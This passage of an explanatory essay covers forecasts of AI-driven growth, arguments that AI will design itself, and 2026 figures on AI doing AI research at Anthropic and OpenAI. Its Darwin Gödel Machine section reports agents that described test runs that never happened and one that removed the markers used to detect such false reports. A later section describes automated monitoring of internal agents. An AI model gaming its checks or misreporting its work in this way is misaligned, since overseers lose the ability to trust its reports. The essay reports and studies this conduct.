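4. Cutting a cost by 15% raises productivity by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%.

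Erdil's calculation is simpler than Acemoglu's and gives a slightly higher result. He accepts it as a reasonable estimate for a technology like today's language models but better, but he rejects the premise that AI in ten years will do roughly the same tasks as now. He points to a 2016 magazine table of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. A forecaster who extrapolated from that table would have missed most of what AI became known for by 2025.

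The premise about tasks matters, but a forecast of explosive growth needs a different mechanism. Even if AI affected every task in the economy and every one were worth automating, the same calculation would give a one-time gain of 17.6%.

In a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu described how AI could speed up economic growth. Today a country can double its factories much faster than its workforce, and a second factory is of little use without people to staff it. If AI and robots could do the work, an economy could build them as it builds other machines. Doubling both factories and workers would double output, and owners could invest the extra output in doubling them again. More AI researchers would also produce more inventions, which would speed up growth further. Erdil and Besiroglu thought growth about ten times as fast as today's was plausible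 if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between these in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect large effects spread over decades, as with electricity, because they think AI can change an economy only as fast as people and institutions change how they work, however quickly laboratories improve their models. Their forecast is compatible with Acemoglu's small estimate, since a technology could add little in its first ten years and a great deal over fifty.

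Bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. As Demirer and colleagues note, Jones (2026) shows that if the tasks AI can do and the tasks it can't do are complements, even fully automating the first kind produces only a finite gain. In the formula above, with σ at 0.25, if AI's contribution became infinite and the work that only people can do had a weight of 5%, output would rise 2.7-fold. If that weight were 0.1%, output would rise tenfold. This estimate of σ comes from software, and nobody knows whether it applies to the whole economy. If σ were above 1, there would be no ceiling. Still, the calculation shows why forecasters disagree so much about growth. A forecast that AI will do nearly all tasks sounds similar to a forecast that it will do all of them, but the two can imply completely different rates of growth.

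Experts with access to the same evidence can disagree for a long time. Fortune (2026) reports that Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson have been arguing publicly for months, and that Acemoglu's models yield far lower estimates of productivity gains than Brynjolfsson's.

Over a century, compounding magnifies differences in growth rates. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it will be (1 + *g*)^*T* times as large after *T* years.

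| Yearly growth | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2-fold | 7-fold |
| 3% | 1.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 30% | 14-fold | 248-billion-fold |

Over a hundred years, annual growth of 2% would make the world about 7.2 times as rich, while 3% would make it about 19 times as rich. That one-point difference is well within the range of ordinary disagreement among economists. Adding Acemoglu's 0.7% per decade to 2% annual growth would make the world about 7.8 times as rich over the same period.

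No one takes the last figure in the table literally. Sunlight brings the Earth roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use. If the economy grew 248-billion-fold and each unit of output needed only a thousandth of today's energy, the economy would need more than 20,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Growth at 30% would have to slow long before then, or most of the economy would have to leave the Earth. "Output" would probably also mean nothing over such a change, since statisticians compare output in different years using the prices of similar goods.

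People who expect explosive growth don't have to assume it would last a century, however. Ten years of 30% annual growth would expand the economy about as much as 89 years at 3%. The dispute is over whether such a decade could happen, and a forecaster can think it could without having any idea how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

### If AI could do all the work

Most of the delays so far depend on people, who review the code, rebuild the factories and lobby for rules. One objection is that AI able to do any job could also review the code and rebuild the factories, and would find ways around any remaining delays.

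Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* makes the case in its title, although its author usually thinks people overestimate AI's short-term effects. He accepts that regulation, worries about jobs and new bottlenecks will slow AI down "for a while". He imagines a company or country landing ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. The robots build enough equipment to double their number every year, reaching about ten million by 2065. Better technology then halves the doubling time, and by 2075 there are ten trillion. The usual obstacles don't apply on Ceres because nobody there loses a job or has to grant a permit.

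The arithmetic is right, and the example shows that obstacles on Earth need not apply elsewhere. But the story starts with thirty years of progress in materials and a trillion-dollar project that somebody on Earth has to fund and allow. It also assumes that robots can copy their whole supply chain, including the chips, from what they find on an asteroid. The essay supports its wider case with a graph of world output growing at an ever faster rate. A reader comments below the essay that, on a logarithmic scale, growth since 1950 looks like a plain exponential, meaning the percentage rate has stayed about the same.

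Greater intelligence also cannot eliminate all the waiting involved in developing and using technology. A drug trial that measures five-year survival, for example, has to follow patients for five years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* takes very fast AI progress seriously, but acknowledges that even AI that surpasses people in general ability might not speed up technology much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would have to set up supply chains for special materials, and both would have to comply with regulations. In its example, AI could help design a vaccine quickly, but somebody would still have to manufacture the doses and give them to one person after another.

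AI might shorten some of these waits by simulating experiments or choosing better ones. But some changes also need consent, and a government that refuses to license driverless lorries isn't refusing because it lacks intelligence. AI could persuade voters or make refusal expensive, and a country that refuses might fall behind one that agrees. Knowing what AI can do doesn't tell us whether people would then give way, because that depends on politics.

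These delays matter less to longer-range forecasts. If they add twenty years, a forecast for 2035 that leaves them out will be badly wrong, but a forecast for 2126 could still be right that machines do most of the work. That later forecast would be much less reliable on who owns the machines and what everyone else lives on, because those depend on laws and bargains that people will make before then.

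## The argument that AI will design and program itself

If machines may one day do most of the world's work, they may also take over the work of building AI. The usual case for expecting this has four premises:

1. Designing and programming AI is intellectual work.
2. Machines will eventually be able to do any intellectual work that people can do.
3. AI development will continue long enough for machines to reach that point.
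4. Developers will then have reason to hand the work over.

If all four are true, AI systems will eventually design and program AI systems.

This last step needs one more assumption, because people don't always do what they have reason to do. In a footnote to *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers states the assumption that someone who is able to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. Premise 4 therefore has to mean that some developer has a strong enough reason to act and that nobody stops them.

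Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. Machines only have to match people at AI research, so someone could doubt that a machine will ever write a great novel and still accept the conclusion.

The conclusion can also be fairly uncertain even if all four premises are plausible. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a 95% chance and the other three 90%, 85% and 80%, in each case assuming that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 58%.

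### Good, Solomonoff and Chalmers

I. J. Good had the main idea by 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work "designing an even better machine". The better-known version of his argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

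That inference is valid, but it relies mostly on Good's definition, which requires an ultraintelligent machine to be better than any person at designing machines. A machine that was poor at this would not count as ultraintelligent, however good it was at everything else. The definition also compares the machine with individuals. A machine could outperform every engineer at a company individually and still do worse than a thousand of them working together.

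Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. Chalmers reports that Good expected one by 2000.

Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, divided the path into stages and estimated the time between them in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The table adds up these estimates, taking "a few years" to mean ten.

| Milestone | Expected between |
|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1986 and 2035 |
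| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 1991 and 2045 |
| A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | 1991 and 2045 |
| A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in chosen fields | 2001 and 2055 |
| A machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community | 2011 and 2065 |
| A machine with many times that capacity | 2022 and 2076 |

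In Solomonoff's sequence, machines start helping to improve themselves before they reach human level. That part of the forecast looks accurate, because AI systems now do useful work on AI research and read English well. But he thought the general theory was the main bottleneck, and developers built today's systems without such a theory, by training large neural networks.

Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step assumes no "defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention.

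Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+ relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning program or train it for longer.

A critic writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, but his definitions assume that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across people, mice and machines. He offers another version for readers who doubt this, replacing intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of that ability. This version better fits the claim that AI will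 design and program itself, because we can ask whether a program can write another that programs better than it does without having a general theory of intelligence.

### Why an explosion is a further claim

Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this argument assumes, without stating it, that the process can repeat. The first machine must design a second, the second must design a third, and each must be better at design than the one before.

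Chalmers considers the first machine more intelligent than any person, and the ratio of its intelligence to its creator's. If each machine can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least that ratio, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. For example, if each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator and superintelligence means 100 times the human level, it takes 49 generations to get there, because 1.1^49 is about 107.

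The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that it could fail, for instance if each generation's gain were smaller than the last. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't determine how long a generation takes, so 49 generations could take about four years at one a month or 49 years at one a year.

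The claim that AI will design and program itself does not require an intelligence explosion. If an AI company replaced all its researchers with machines that worked exactly as fast and as well, AI would be designing AI, but progress would be no faster than before. Evidence against an explosion is therefore often not evidence against self-designing AI, and several of the best-known objections are about explosions.

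### Is the work only intellectual?

AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and they run those experiments on chips that other people design, manufacture, power and pay for. Some critics conclude that the whole economy, not just AI researchers, improves AI.

Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, so machines that build machines would be less of a change than they seem. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel, whose engineers design new chips on computers that contain its earlier ones. Better chips allow better simulations and let software do more of the design work. Intel has therefore been improving its own design tools for decades, yet its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on AI software, limits on hardware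 and energy would soon hold them back.

In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than its own. He thought this takes a civilisation, in which billions of people build on what earlier generations learned, and he expected that a single AI system couldn't do it alone either.

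These are good objections to the idea that one program in a basement could rewrite itself into a superintelligence, but they are weaker against premise 1. A human programmer also depends on power stations she didn't build and textbooks she didn't write, but we still say she wrote the program. An AI system could use the same textbooks and buy the same electricity. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) repeats a related argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace the entire world economy, so it would do better to specialise and trade, as people do.

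Running experiments is not much of an obstacle either, because most AI experiments take place inside computers. An AI agent can start a training run and read the results, whereas a chemist's AI assistant might need a robot to handle the test tubes. Waiting for training runs to finish limits how fast the agent can work, but it doesn't require a human to do the work instead.

The objections show that the argument needs to define where AI research ends. If "building AI" includes mining the metals and manufacturing the chips, AI would need robots to do all of it, and the claim becomes much harder to satisfy. AI R&D in the usual sense excludes those jobs but includes deciding what to work on, which is partly a decision about whose money to spend. People might keep that decision for themselves even if a machine could make it well, but that would be a problem for premise 4 rather than premise 1.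 For research and engineering in the ordinary sense, premise 1 seems close to true.

### Could machines do all of it?

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. According to Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, there seems to be no principle that would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any living person.

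The second argument is more persuasive, since evolution is known to have produced human intelligence. But evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and Chalmers admits that it may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to copy. These arguments make human-level AI look possible in principle, but give little idea of when it will arrive. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

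#### Machines that originate nothing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, a machine could carry out its designers' ideas about AI but could not come up with its own.

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him and that a machine might learn. He estimated that about sixty people writing code at his pace would need fifty years to program an adult mind, and he wanted a quicker method. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes his alternative, which was to program something like a child's mind and then teach it.

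Modern training is a version of that idea. It produces abilities that nobody knew how to program, which answers Lovelace's objection in its original form.

Even if AI systems only recombine what was in their training data, as a more modern critic might say, this may limit them less than it sounds. Researchers also recombine old ideas, and a good test can identify the useful combinations even if the process that produced them had no insight. It is harder to test choices about which problems are worth working on, and Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to make them. Those gaps are evidence against full automation soon, but they don't show that it is impossible.

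#### Gödel's theorems

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving theorems, if it covers ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that such a statement is true, so the human mind must be more than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar view.

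The usual reply is that a person can see that the statement is true only if she knows the rules are consistent, and that nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a human brain. Chalmers adds that AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer program. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no program can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too. This second reply defends the possibility of AI in general, but would not help someone who expects AI to run on computers like today's.

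A more relevant problem is that, as Gödel also showed, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose an AI will hand over to a successor only after proving that everything the successor can prove is true. If the successor uses the same rules, that proof would also show that the rules are consistent, which the first AI can't prove. It could therefore approve only successors with weaker rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013.

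It is very hard to guarantee mathematically that a long line of AI successors will be safe, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prevent machines from building them. People built today's AI by trying things and testing the results, without proving anything about the reliability of their own minds, and a machine can do the same.

#### The chimpanzee argument

Hall also considers the argument that people, being animals, may be unable to build an AI as intelligent as themselves. Chimpanzees learn and use tools, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they try. A related question is whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one, which Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, treats as the fundamental open problem of the field.

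People can build a machine that surpasses them at a single ability. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov at chess, but their machine did. Designers need to know how to build and test a system with an ability, but they don't need the ability themselves. This does not settle whether people can build machines that surpass them at every ability, because the ability to do AI research might be much harder to build than the ability to play chess.

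Hall replies that chimpanzees don't have science. Each person's learning has limits, but a scientific community can go on learning after its members die, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He thinks the machines would have to be as capable as research scientists before they could improve themselves without limit.

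This reply doesn't account for the differences among a community's members. Hall thinks communities succeed partly because their members are wrong in different ways, so someone eventually looks in the right place. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake. Developers could train different models or give the copies different instructions, but nobody knows how much variety a machine community would need.

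For a long time, the history of AI also seemed to support the chimpanzee argument. Researchers tried for decades to write programs that kept improving themselves, but the programs stopped making progress. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, for example, did well on several kinds of problem, but Solomonoff reports that it failed to find good new rules of thumb for improving itself. By 2007 sceptics were using the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit.

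Hall rejected the sceptics' conclusion but still expected AI to learn to program late. He thought that, on any reasonable extrapolation, the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. Programming instead became one of the first professional jobs in which AI was widely useful. The decades of failure in automatic programming were evidence about the methods people had tried, and a different method worked much better.

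Taken together, the objections in principle give little reason to reject premise 2. It could still be false for some reason nobody has identified.

### Two ways for a program to rewrite itself

Yampolskiy distinguishes two approaches to self-improvement. In one, the system searches for changes it can prove are improvements. In the other, it has enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement.

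The best-known design for the first approach is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It works as follows:

1. Programmers give the machine a starting program, a goal it can score as a number, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code and what the programmers know about its surroundings.
2. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks. Another part, the proof searcher, goes through possible rewrites of the code and possible proofs about them.
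3. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will lead to a higher expected score than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite and carries on with the new code.

The comparison in step 3 is demanding because a proof has to show that it isn't worth continuing to search for an even better rewrite.

A rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher, but it can't change the limits of the hardware. The machine judges every rewrite by its present goal, so it would rarely have grounds to replace that goal. Yampolskiy says this type of search is guaranteed to find a better program if one exists, but that holds only for programs that the machine can prove are better. And if the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine can validly prove that a harmful change is useful.

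The main obstacle is the size of the search. A program only 100 characters long, with 256 possible values for each character, has more than 10^240 possible versions. The machine must also find a proof to go with the program. Yampolskiy considers the approach infeasible in practice, and Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement for proof. Their system, which they describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, works on coding agents, each consisting of a language model and ordinary software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The procedure has five steps:

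1. Test one starting agent on a set of programming problems and put it in an archive with its score.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have a better chance, but weaker ones can still be chosen.
3. Have a language model study the records of the parent's failures and suggest a change. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.
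5. Go back to step 2.

Keeping the weaker agents is useful because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in one standard test, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On a second test, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The useful changes included better tools for editing files.

| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
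|---|---|---|
| Reason to accept a change | A proof that it is useful | Test results |
| What it can change | All of its software | The software around the language model |
| What it can't change | Its hardware | The model's parameters, the tests and the rules for running the archive |
| How it can go wrong | False axioms, or no proof in a reasonable time | Changes that raise the score without helping |

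Zhang and colleagues saw the last of these problems in practice. Some agents' output described test runs that never happened, so the researchers scored agents on how well they avoided this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore real but limited evidence for premise 2. It shows that a program can make useful changes to its own code, including the code it uses to make later changes. But people chose the tests, and the agents improved the tools that a fixed language model uses without ever training a new model. That is still some way from designing a successor.

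A program can also soon stop gaining from rewriting itself. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The program keeps doing the same job in the same basic way, so it soon runs out of waste to remove. To keep improving, a system would have to find new designs several times, and in 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no software that could do so.

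### Will anyone stop it?

Even if machines could do AI research, a nuclear war or a long economic collapse might end AI development first. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives about a 75% chance that people will produce human-level AI within about 300 years if there are no major disasters. As an illustration, if such a disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for 300 years would be about 74%, and the chance of human-level AI in that time would be at least 0.74 × 0.75, or about 56%. It would be higher if AI could arrive before a disaster or despite one.

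A setback would have to be permanent to make premise 3 false. If civilisation collapsed and recovered two centuries later, people could start building AI again, and "eventually" allows for the delay.

A simple economic argument supports premise 4. Solomonoff guessed in 1985 that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, and that the price would halve every four years. On those figures, the hardware would cost about $310,000 after twenty years and keep getting cheaper, while human researchers would not. He also pointed out that training the first intelligent machine is expensive, but copying what it has learned to a second one costs very little. A company that trained one good AI researcher could therefore make thousands of copies of it.

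Competition gives developers another reason to build human-level AI. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power might build it first. That was one conversation, but the same reasoning appears in later disputes over whether to slow AI down.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, meaning that people could go on but decide not to. Ord lists several restrictions that governments or companies could put on AI that improves AI, including close monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, pauses at set levels and bans on some approaches. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) claims that designers could prevent recursive self-improvement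 entirely by allowing machines to use only methods that people have approved in advance. Such a machine would not copy itself to finish a job faster unless people had approved copying. This might work for a particular machine, but someone else could build one without the restriction, and a developer who wants new research methods has an obvious reason to do so.

Chalmers also mentions that very intelligent machines might decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because a successor would not be in their interests.

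A complete ban on the work would have to last and cover everyone who could break it. That is a lot to expect over centuries, especially if computing becomes cheap enough for small groups to do the research. A more modest option is for people to let AI do the design work but keep the right to approve it.

Keeping a person in the design process would defeat only the strongest form of the claim, that AI design will be fully automated. Suppose every country required a person to read and approve the plan for each new AI system. Machines might still do 99.9% of the work, and almost anyone would then say that AI designs AI. The argument therefore supports supervised design much better than full automation, which also depends on people giving up a role they could keep without losing much.

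### Testing an undated claim

Several people have put dates on versions of this argument. Good's date of 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. A missed date is only weak evidence against the same claim made without a date.

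Each year that passes without self-designing AI is only weak evidence that it will never arrive. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance of never arriving and spreads the other 90% evenly over the next hundred years. The probability of "never" should rise to about 11% after ten years without it, and to about 18% after fifty. The claim is testable in this sense, but most of the people now arguing about it would not live to see much of a result.

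Dated markers give faster answers, particularly if each one tests a different premise. Here are four that people could check at the end of 2036:

| Marker | Premise it tests | What failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| A company develops a leading model without people doing any of the research or engineering, though people still make the chips | 1 | Some of the work needs more than thinking, or the company chose to keep its staff |
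| An AI system, given only a budget and an instruction to build a better model, trains one that beats it on tests it has never seen | 2 | Machines still lack some ability that AI research needs |
| Developers are still training new leading models | 3 | A disaster, a ban or a lack of money has stopped them |
| A company lets an AI system choose its research programme for a year without human approval | 4 | People don't trust the system, or the law forbids it |

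The second marker is the most useful for judging what machines can do, because outsiders could run the test without waiting for any company to change how it works. They would have to agree in advance on the budget, the tests and what counts as human help. If machines passed by 2036 but people still approved every new model, that would not mean the technology had failed. If machines failed with a budget that had been enough for human researchers, premise 2 would look less likely to come true soon, though it might still come true later.

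## How much AI research and programming AI does now

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at some leading AI companies and carrying out many of the research tasks that people gave them. This puts them at the first of the four degrees of self-design for most programming and at the second for a growing share of research. They also lead some individual tasks, but the third degree requires leading the design of a whole successor, which is a much bigger job. Nearly all the figures come from AI companies measuring their own work, and each depends on what the company chose to count.

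### Code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because the records sometimes don't attribute Claude's code to it, and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

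*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes a statement from Google that it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though how much depends on the task. The statement gives no percentage to compare with Anthropic's.

AI writes a smaller share of code outside the AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company's share at 70 to 90%. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025, and a study in the journal *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of one common type of code on GitHub in the United States.

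The share of code lines written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI contributes. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and AI writes 80% of the total, the total is 500 lines. At 90%, it is 1,000. The engineer would be five or ten times as productive if every line were worth the same, but the extra lines are usually worth less. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that a 90% share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value.

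Some of the extra code is useful but would never have been a priority. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so counting it as four years of saved labour would be misleading.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues likewise found that AI increased lines of code much more than releases. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because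 METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Many Anthropic employees, though not all, think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. People still have to review the code, and Anthropic says this has become a bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this automated review on old code, it found about a third of the bugs that had caused past failures of the company's public website.

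### How long a task can be

METR's task time horizon is the best-known measure from outside the AI companies. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then has an AI system attempt them all and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, and the AI may finish a task much faster than a person would.

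According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for its model Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. That is a 180-fold increase, or about one doubling every 3.2 months. METR found that the horizon for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, which is near the longest it can measure without new tasks.

METR has reached this ceiling because it needs failures as well as successes to fit a curve. If a system completes nearly everything in the collection, METR cannot tell whether its success rate would fall to 50% on 20-hour tasks or 200-hour tasks. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore the last of these figures that is an estimate rather than a lower bound.

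A system with a horizon of 16 hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so people can't count on it to work alone for two working days. As a simplification, suppose that a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour's worth of work. If *h* is the horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 0.5^(*t*/*h*). With a horizon of 16 hours, the system would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about five hours, 90% of those that take about two and a half hours, and 99% of those that take 14 minutes. Someone who needs the work to be right nearly every time would still have to check most of it.

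METR also has to use tasks that it can score. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that AI can do well on benchmarks without making real work more productive. It cites a 2026 study of SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software. Whitfill and colleagues found that many of the fixes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge.

### OpenAI's research intern

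In October 2025 Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had the intern-level assistant. The first forecast is a rare example of a dated forecast about AI research that seems to have come true on time, but OpenAI made the forecast, decided what counted as intern-level and judged whether it had succeeded.

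OpenAI's own data show that the intern often needs help. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, according to a Ukrainian news report on the September announcement, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents succeed without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

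The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
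| Building environments in which models train and take tests | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run mostly requires an agent to notice when something goes wrong. Building a training environment is more like design work, because it requires deciding what the model should learn and how to reward it. Agents failed at building these environments about 70% of the time.

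OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. The figures understate the progress if staff started handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks from OpenAI's real work has a 50% horizon of roughly three hours or less, much lower than the at least 12 hours that METR's tests gave for models released months earlier. The two figures come from different models and tasks, and OpenAI's task lengths are only estimates. But the gap is large enough to suggest that METR's horizons overstate how much ordinary research an agent can finish alone.

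OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by August the research division was running 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. In June, the agents' total had still been lower than the people's. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth were using at least $23,000 worth.

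However, the time and money spent on agents don't measure the value of their work, since an agent can spend eight hours on a wrong approach. OpenAI tried to measure that value more directly by asking 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the researchers find the agents useful.

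### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the company's whole research process. It uses Epoch AI's scale, on which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction at level 3 and "leads" the task at level 4. According to Mint, the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3.

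The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may partly be an effect of the scale rather than a sudden leap in ability. If Claude was just short of leading many similar tasks in February, a modest improvement could have let it lead all of them at once. The same improvement would have barely changed the index if Claude had been further from leading those tasks.

Anthropic based the index on records of its work, including messages in Slack, an office chat program, and used its own models to rate the work. A model might be too generous to work that it or a similar model did. The ratings also depend on what was written down. An agent leaves a record of almost everything it does, but two researchers who drop a bad idea over lunch may leave none, so the records probably miss some of the human judgment. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges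 the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method. Without a standard method, companies can't yet compare their figures, though Anthropic can compare its own from month to month if it doesn't change its method.

Supervision at level 4 may mean that a person sees only a small part of what an agent does. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far more than its staff could watch. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked roughly 21,000 of the billion or more decisions that month, about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious. These checks are for dangerous behaviour, and engineers separately review the results of the research.

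### When there is a score to beat

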